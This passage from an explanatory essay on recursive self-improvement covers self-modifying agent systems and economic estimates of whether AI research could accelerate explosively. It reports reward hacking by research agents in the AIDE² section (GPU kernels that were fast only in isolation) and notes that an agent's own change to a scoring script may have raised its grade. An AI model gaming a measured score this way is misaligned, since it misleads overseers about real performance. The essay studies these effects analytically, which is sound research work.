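Two comparison runs each left out one part of the system. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so the agents could improve but the improver could not. The other had no archive, so the system always built on its latest version. Both did worse than the full system. Only the run with the fixed improver bears on k. It had the same starting agent and number of rounds as the full system, so its lower score suggests that the later improvers were better than the first. But the comparison covers a whole series of changing improvers, and without a swap test it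 doesn't show how large k is.

The design also rests on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding problems is better at modifying itself.

### Scores that poorly predict descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, using the family trees of agents that such systems produce. They compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench problems and 0.38 on Polyglot. In SICA, a similar system, it was 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's own score therefore accounts for only about 7–19% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

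Noisy scores would make the link look weaker than it is. Inheritance would make it look stronger, because a child starts with its parent's code, so a strong agent would tend to have strong descendants even if it were a poor improver. Either way, the benchmark score is a weak guide to which agent should make the next change.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to build on by the combined results of each agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 problems and its two children solve 5 each, while agent B solves 4 and its two children solve 7 each. A and its children have solved 16 of 30 problems, and B and its children have solved 18, so the system is more likely to build on B, although A is the better coder.

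With 800 evaluations, each a test of one agent on one problem, this method raised the score on 60 SWE-bench problems from 40% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, two problems fewer. The difference in processor time was larger. This method used 517 hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though part of that difference came from running more steps in parallel. People devised the new way of choosing parents, so the reduction in time is evidence that a better loop helps, but it does not show whether the agents became better improvers.

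### Hyperagents and a real swap test

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to turn test logs into an instruction about what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable also. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself.

The researchers first let hyperagents evolve on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. They then had the evolved meta agents produce an agent for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds and could not change itself during the test.

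| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy (median of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The first and third rows are a true swap test because both improvers started from the same task agent. The evolved improver did far better. It had picked up general working habits, such as keeping a record of scores and writing notes to its successors. One note recorded that the latest version was accepting 94% of papers after an overcorrection, and the next note gave thresholds to fix this. When the researchers ran the same kind of test with agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolved improvers gained nothing on mathematics grading, so whatever they had learned did not carry over.

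The contrast between 0 and 0.62 probably overstates the improved improver's advantage. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, even though the underlying model had some ability to grade, so an improver could make a large gain immediately by fixing the format. Giving both improvers the same number of rounds also doesn't guarantee equal spending.

A longer experiment ran the loop for 200 rounds and let the meta agents keep changing. Accuracy reached 0.64 when the loop started from evolved hyperagents and 0.61 when it started from the original hyperagent, a difference that was not statistically significant. With these gains, the formula gives k = 0.03/0.61, or about 0.05. The most favourable ends of the two confidence intervals give only 0.41. But this benchmark could not have shown a k of 1, because that would have required an accuracy of 122%.

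A strong starting point left less room for improvement. Over 200 rounds, an evolved meta agent modified a human-built grader that already scored 0.67 on the test problems, and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

In July 2026 the company Weco AI announced AIDE², which applies the idea to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves programs on tasks such as training a model, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the rewrite if the new version earns a higher grade on data that the research agent never sees.

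The system ran unattended for eight days and accepted seven of the 99 rewrites it proposed. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing Weco's own research agent, which took two years of human work and scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent's search method maintained several approaches at once, and the agent replaced the full history in its prompts with short summaries, making the prompts 7 to 50 times smaller.

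Weco's human-designed agent ran the outer loop from start to finish, using a stronger language model than the agents it rewrote. Each new version became the code that this agent edited in the next round, and no new version took over the editing. The improvements that arrived late in the run, at steps 63 and 85, therefore can't be evidence that the improver was getting better.

The gains carried over to other work. On four outside benchmarks, including one on the physics of weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the human-designed one. An intermediate version from step 47 beat the final agent on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not improve performance on every benchmark.

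The final agent also did less reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without doing the intended job. To test for it, Srikanth and colleagues had agents write GPU kernels that ran fast in isolation, then checked whether the speedup carried over to real training programs. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) to 32% (12 cases), compared with 39% (15 cases) for the human-designed agent. The July announcement had reported a fall from 63% to 34%, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026). Some of the rise in the final agent's grade may come from one of its own changes, which repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed.

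Srikanth and colleagues tried an improved agent as the improver, in what they call the ignition test. They put the step-47 agent in the outer loop and compared it with the human-designed agent. Both started from the same research agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

| Agent in the outer loop | Average final grade | Steps to get near it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 0.782 | about 40 |
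| Step-47 version | 0.780 | about 20 |

Based on the final grades, k is about zero. The step counts hint that the improved improver works twice as fast, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to call either agent better, and they judged further runs too expensive. In the long Hyperagents experiment, the improved improver may also have made faster progress at first, but it reached about the same final result. Something other than the improver may therefore have determined the final results of these searches.

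### A plateau set by the evaluator

The evaluator may be one limit on self-improvement. In a July 2026 post from the University of Cambridge, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that a self-improving agent can only become as good as the test that scores it. In their long runs with a fixed test, the search stalled once all the candidates looked about equally good.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSWE, a set of coding problems. A search with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents after its best one solved 75.0% of the held-out problems. A quarter of the problems were still unsolved, so there was room for improvement, and the test was more likely too imprecise to detect it. Suppose one agent truly solves 75% of such problems and another 77%. If each is tested on its own random sample, they need about 3,600 problems apiece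 before the gap is twice its standard error. Halving the gap would quadruple that number, while testing both agents on the same problems would reduce it. A test of fixed size therefore cannot reliably detect improvements below a certain size, even if the improver is still finding them.

Iacob and colleagues responded by letting the evaluator improve too. Their system divides the search into periods. Within a period, one AI reviewer judges every agent's work, while the search generates candidate reviewers alongside the agents. At the end of the period, a candidate replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, since keeping them would mix two standards. Each period is twice as long as the last, which limits the amount of rescoring. In a run of 1,000 evaluations, replacing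 the reviewer at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 requires rescoring at most 1,023 results. Replacing it after every step could require rescoring nearly 500,000.

With a reviewer added to the ordinary tests, the best coding agent solved 82.1% of the held-out DeepSWE problems. The search that used the reviewer matched the fixed-evaluator search at equal token use, then kept improving. Part of the gain may simply come from having a second opinion. The method also helped where no automatic test exists. A panel of four AI reviewers, one of them produced by the same system, accepted 40.5% of its papers, compared with 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search. A hand-built system still produced more mathematical proofs that earned full marks.

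These results suggest that some plateaus come from the evaluator and, as with compilers, don't mean that good changes have run out. But there is still a limit, now set by the examples with known answers, which are fixed and were supplied by people.

### What checking costs

Greater precision costs money. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how much of agents' spending goes to improvement as they work through a series of tasks and learn from them. It counted every token used to propose, test and write changes, including changes the agent rejected. In three methods that test their changes, checking accounted for 75–94% of these tokens.

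The researchers compared these methods with one that does no checking at all. After every four tasks, the agent looks over its failures and revises a single page of notes, which it then reads before each new task. These are the results for 89 command-line tasks with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| Method | Tasks solved | Total tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 |
| Notes only | 78.7% | 215 |
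| Meta-Harness (rewrites the scaffold) | 77.5% | 763 |
| RRSI (rewrites the scaffold) | 74.2% | 606 |
| EvoSkill (writes reusable skills) | 71.9% | 899 |

Across four combinations of model and task, the notes matched or beat all three more elaborate methods and used 66–71% fewer tokens on average. In the run above, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest old versions of itself and 182 million on the tasks.

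An improver evidently doesn't need an evaluator when a bad change does little harm. A misleading note wastes some effort, but a faulty rewrite of a scaffold can stop the agent from working.

A short series of tasks also disadvantages methods that use many tokens upfront. Meta-Harness used 30 million fewer tokens than the notes did on the tasks, but it used 578 million on improvement. If it had then stopped searching and kept saving tokens at the same rate, it would have made up the 578 million after about 1,700 tasks, but the series had only 89.

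Testing less often can also save time. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes ELITE, a system that has several copies of an agent each try a different change, then reads their code and merges the compatible parts without scoring them on tasks. It raised a coding agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but took about nine and three times as long, respectively.

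### Estimates of k

| System | Best estimate of k | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | below 1 by the end | it stalled even with Lenat's help |
| Gödel machine | none | the design is theoretical |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | above 0, size unknown | a fixed improver did worse over 80 rounds |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | none | it tracked descendants' scores without swapping improvers |
| Hyperagents | about 0.05 | 200 rounds from evolved and original hyperagents; could be zero |
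| AIDE² | about 0 | the ignition test, with three runs for each agent |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | none | it compared evaluators rather than improvers |

None of these results shows a k near 1, although the two numerical estimates are rough and the Hyperagents benchmark was too easy to reveal one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* finds that no study of AI research agents has yet turned progress on research tasks into lasting gains in the improvement process. All the language-model systems in the table kept the model's weights fixed and changed only the code around it. A loop that also trained better models could have a very different k, and the best evidence about such a loop comes from AI research as a whole.

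## Whether gains in AI research outrun its rising difficulty

Economists estimate k for AI research as a whole with an equation they first used for entire economies. The equation compares how much research effort each improvement adds with how much harder the next improvement is to find.

### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research turns into technical progress. For AI software, it is

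dA/dt = θ E^λ A^(1 − β).

A is software efficiency, which doubles when a given result takes half as much computation. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The other two symbols describe what holds research back:

- λ captures duplicated effort. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, progress is only 1.41 times as fast, because people try the same ideas or get in one another's way.
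- β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is the effect Thorstad stresses. If β = 0, a fixed team improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, the team's growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, θ E^λ A^(−β). It stays constant only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of effort supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. This is the returns ratio:

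r = λ/β.

Now suppose AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β),

and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises with A if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. Measured in doublings, r is also the k of a fully automated research field, because one doubling of efficiency doubles the effort, and that supports r further doublings. If r is below 1, efficiency never quite stops rising, since the AI researchers keep working, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

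Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table is based on the assumptions that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Third doubling | 10.9 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 19.7 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 87 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
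| All ten doublings | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

The first three doublings take 25 months with r = 0.7 and 16 months with r = 1.2, so telling the two apart would take a while. The pace also depends on λ. With r = 1.2 but λ = 0.5, ten doublings take 3.9 years instead of 3.1.

The symbol r can cause confusion because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the returns ratio, λ/β. Both have their threshold at 1, but they differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the returns ratio is 0.8 and the exponent is 0.9.

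### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires records of both efficiency and the effort behind it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) has its most detailed software data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. It uses 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and measures effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day. Its best estimate of r is 0.82, with a standard error of 0.15, so progress would probably have slowed if testing had grown only as fast as Stockfish's efficiency.

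A common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of testing, gives a very different answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. The shortcut works only when both have settled into steady growth, and Stockfish's record was less regular, with a jump in 2020 when developers added a small neural network.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and his co-authors had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote papers on the subject.

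| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under given limits | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges extend well below it. The ranges are wide because each estimate depends on a single growth rate. The rate for SAT solvers is rough because it combines a study's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the rule that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years. For the whole US economy, Erdil and colleagues put r at only about 0.25, and their data could not rule out that research had no effect on productivity.

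Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's own central estimates of r for AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. The 90% ranges are 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21, and only the last is entirely above the threshold.

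Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.39. Chan and colleagues calculate from these values that if AI did all the research and nothing else limited it, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

However, a λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, when duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. One likely reason is that computing power was growing at the same time and its effect was attributed to researchers. λ and β are also hard to estimate separately from these data. For computer vision, the 90% range for λ in *Estimating Idea Production* runs from 0.3 to 6.

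*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) adjusts r for limits on compute and for AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. In its model, r then falls as software approaches a ceiling, guessed to be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. The paper estimates a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Much of this comes from an assumed eightfold jump in the speed of software progress when full automation arrives, whatever the value of r.

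Several forecasts rely on the same thin evidence, so their agreement adds little support for any of them. Forethought draws heavily on the software estimates from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and his co-authors worked. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, takes its value of 1.25 from their paper.

The true r could also be higher than the estimates. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools. They also treat a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of research effort, although a more capable researcher may achieve more than any number of mediocre ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency from capability, with one parameter for how much AI research the same chips can do and another for how quickly the share of tasks requiring humans shrinks.

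### Whether experiments limit progress

The growth equation includes only labour in effort, but researchers also need chips for experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing experiments more carefully, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips caps total effort no matter how many researchers there are.

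Economists often use this formula, here with labour L and compute K given equal weight:

effort = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If L and K both start at 1, ρ is negative, and L alone grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and effort approaches 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, or σ = 0.83, effort can rise up to 32-fold. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a cap of about 30 for this value. With σ = 0.5, effort can only double. Even a 30-fold increase would speed up research dramatically, but only temporarily, because ideas would keep getting harder to find after effort had stopped rising.

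Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much less expensive relative to wages in that period. If a 1% change in the relative price leads companies to use more than 1% more compute per employee, σ is above 1. They tried two versions of the calculation:

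| What researchers need besides labour | Estimate of σ |
|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 |

The first result means labour can readily replace compute. In the second, σ is negative, which is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises. The results conflict because compute became cheaper per unit, but the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of each large experiment rose faster than wages.

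The data are too weak to settle which version is right. They cover 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would bias the estimate of σ if the true ratio changed during the decade, but not if it stayed constant.

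Whether r is the right test depends on σ. When σ is above 1, explosive growth requires only that r exceed 1. When σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that software alone can produce explosive growth only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. They consider this implausible, since a fixed team of humans would then be enough to cause explosive growth.

Forethought assumes that σ is exactly 1, in which case r has to be multiplied by labour's weight in research. It cites interviews in which AI researchers expected to work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If taken literally, this gives compute a weight of about 0.22, since 0.1^0.22 = 0.6, and leaves labour with 0.78. The average r of 1.39 would then fall to 1.08, barely above the threshold.

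More efficient software might get around the compute limit. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so r above 1 is again enough, whatever σ is. But this fails if researchers need to experiment on models near the frontier, because better software makes those models more powerful too, and the chips can run no more of these experiments than before.

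The answer therefore depends mainly on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. But Muon and other new optimizers looked better in tests on small models than in tests on larger ones.

### Gains that depend on scale

Some software improvements are useful only with a lot of compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the efficiency of initial training improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. At those rates, efficiency would improve about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold at the frontier over five years. The rates differ partly because the transformer brings large gains at high compute and relatively small ones at low compute.

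This is a problem for estimates of r because nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers usually assume that capability C is efficiency A multiplied by training compute T, and then calculate A as C/T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With T fixed at 100, the two formulas give:

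| Efficiency (A) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Under the second formula, automated researchers could invent algorithms ten times as good and gain nothing until the company bought more chips. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the historical record provides little evidence of what software can achieve without that growth. Chan and colleagues agree that this growth biases estimates of r upwards. The size of the bias is uncertain, partly because researchers who expected more compute every year had little reason to look for ideas that work without it.

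In practice, companies would keep buying chips. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, which improves AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can bring progress past the self-sustaining threshold even if software improvements alone cannot. They expect the economic loop to be slower than the software loop.

### How long each round takes

When r is above 1, the growth equation gives infinite efficiency at a finite date. With r = 1.2 in the earlier example, this happens after 55 months, partly because every gain in the equation feeds back into research immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* works out what changes when progress comes in rounds.

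Take the equation dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1. It reaches infinity after one unit of time. Now suppose that a round takes one unit of time and adds A² to A only at the end. The values are then

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

This is faster than any exponential, but every value is finite. If a round takes three months, A passes three million after 15 months.

Growth can become infinite in finite time only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into that time, so the rounds must shorten quickly enough. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit, and growth stays finite at any given time, however large the gain per round. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into twice the length of the first, and adding the same amount in each round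 is enough to make growth infinite within that time.

Training and testing times therefore matter a lot. Chan and colleagues report that a frontier training run can take three months or more. In the earlier table, with r = 1.2, every doubling from the eighth onwards takes less than three months. One training run could produce several doublings at once, but the new model could not help with research until the run finished.

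Developers can shorten a round by improving a model after its initial training or by changing its scaffold, and a scaffold change may take only seconds. But these changes affect a small part of what makes AI better at research, and loops that rewrite only the scaffold have tended to level off. If rounds reach a minimum length and each multiplies efficiency by a fixed factor, growth settles into a fast exponential. This could still be extremely disruptive, since a tenfold gain every three months would make software 10,000 times as efficient in a year.

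An r above 1 is evidence that progress would accelerate, but not that it would approach an asymptote. The essay suggests requiring frontier companies to report how long their rounds take.

### The gain per round in 2026

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, doubling software efficiency less than doubles research effort, and k is smaller than r. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how far AI research was from the threshold in 2026, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

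1. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1.
2. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. For k to reach 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which means about 15% more effort for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that gain compounds at 9% per point, which puts k at about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold increase in research effort over the same 16 points.

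The true figure was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and labour is only one input to research. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would put k between 0.14 and 0.28. However, these estimates of k are averages over a period in which AI went from helping modestly with research to doing much of the coding. The latest point on the index probably added more than the first, so k may have been higher by the end of the period, and newer models may have raised it further.

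k could also rise above 1 for a while and then fall again, once the steps in training that AI can improve approach their limits or the other steps become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

### What company figures measure

AI companies have published several figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Chan and colleagues report the first two in the table, and Cunningham and colleagues report the others.

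| Figure | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | from low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | automation of coding |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | from 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | automation of research |
| Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic | up about 8-fold, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | speed of one activity |
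| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for internal coding | up 100-fold in about six months, to July 2026 | growth of one research input |

The 26% figure from Anthropic helps estimate k, since a larger automated share means better AI adds more effort. None of the three Anthropic figures helps estimate r, which depends on how much progress a given amount of effort brings. This automation may have increased speed only modestly so far. By the rule for the ten-job project, doing 26% of the work instantly makes the whole project only 1.35 times as fast.

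OpenAI's figure is relevant to r because it measures part of research effort. Suppose a company spends 40% of its research budget on people, 50% on compute for experiments and 10% on running AI researchers, and in one year these inputs grow 2-fold, 3.3-fold and 100-fold. Weighting each input's logarithmic growth by its share of spending, research effort grows 3.8-fold. If software efficiency triples in the same year, the shortcut of dividing the logarithmic growth of efficiency by that of effort gives r = 0.82. Leaving the AI researchers out of the budget would give 1.13, which is above the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

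How close E is to being proportional to A depends on whether AI can do the whole job, including having new ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to find a training method as good as one from a human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This is an early result because the comparison covered only one method. In November 2026 AISI reported that AI proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects inside companies, but people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

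Experiments inside the companies could reduce the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then measuring each team's progress. A less expensive option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
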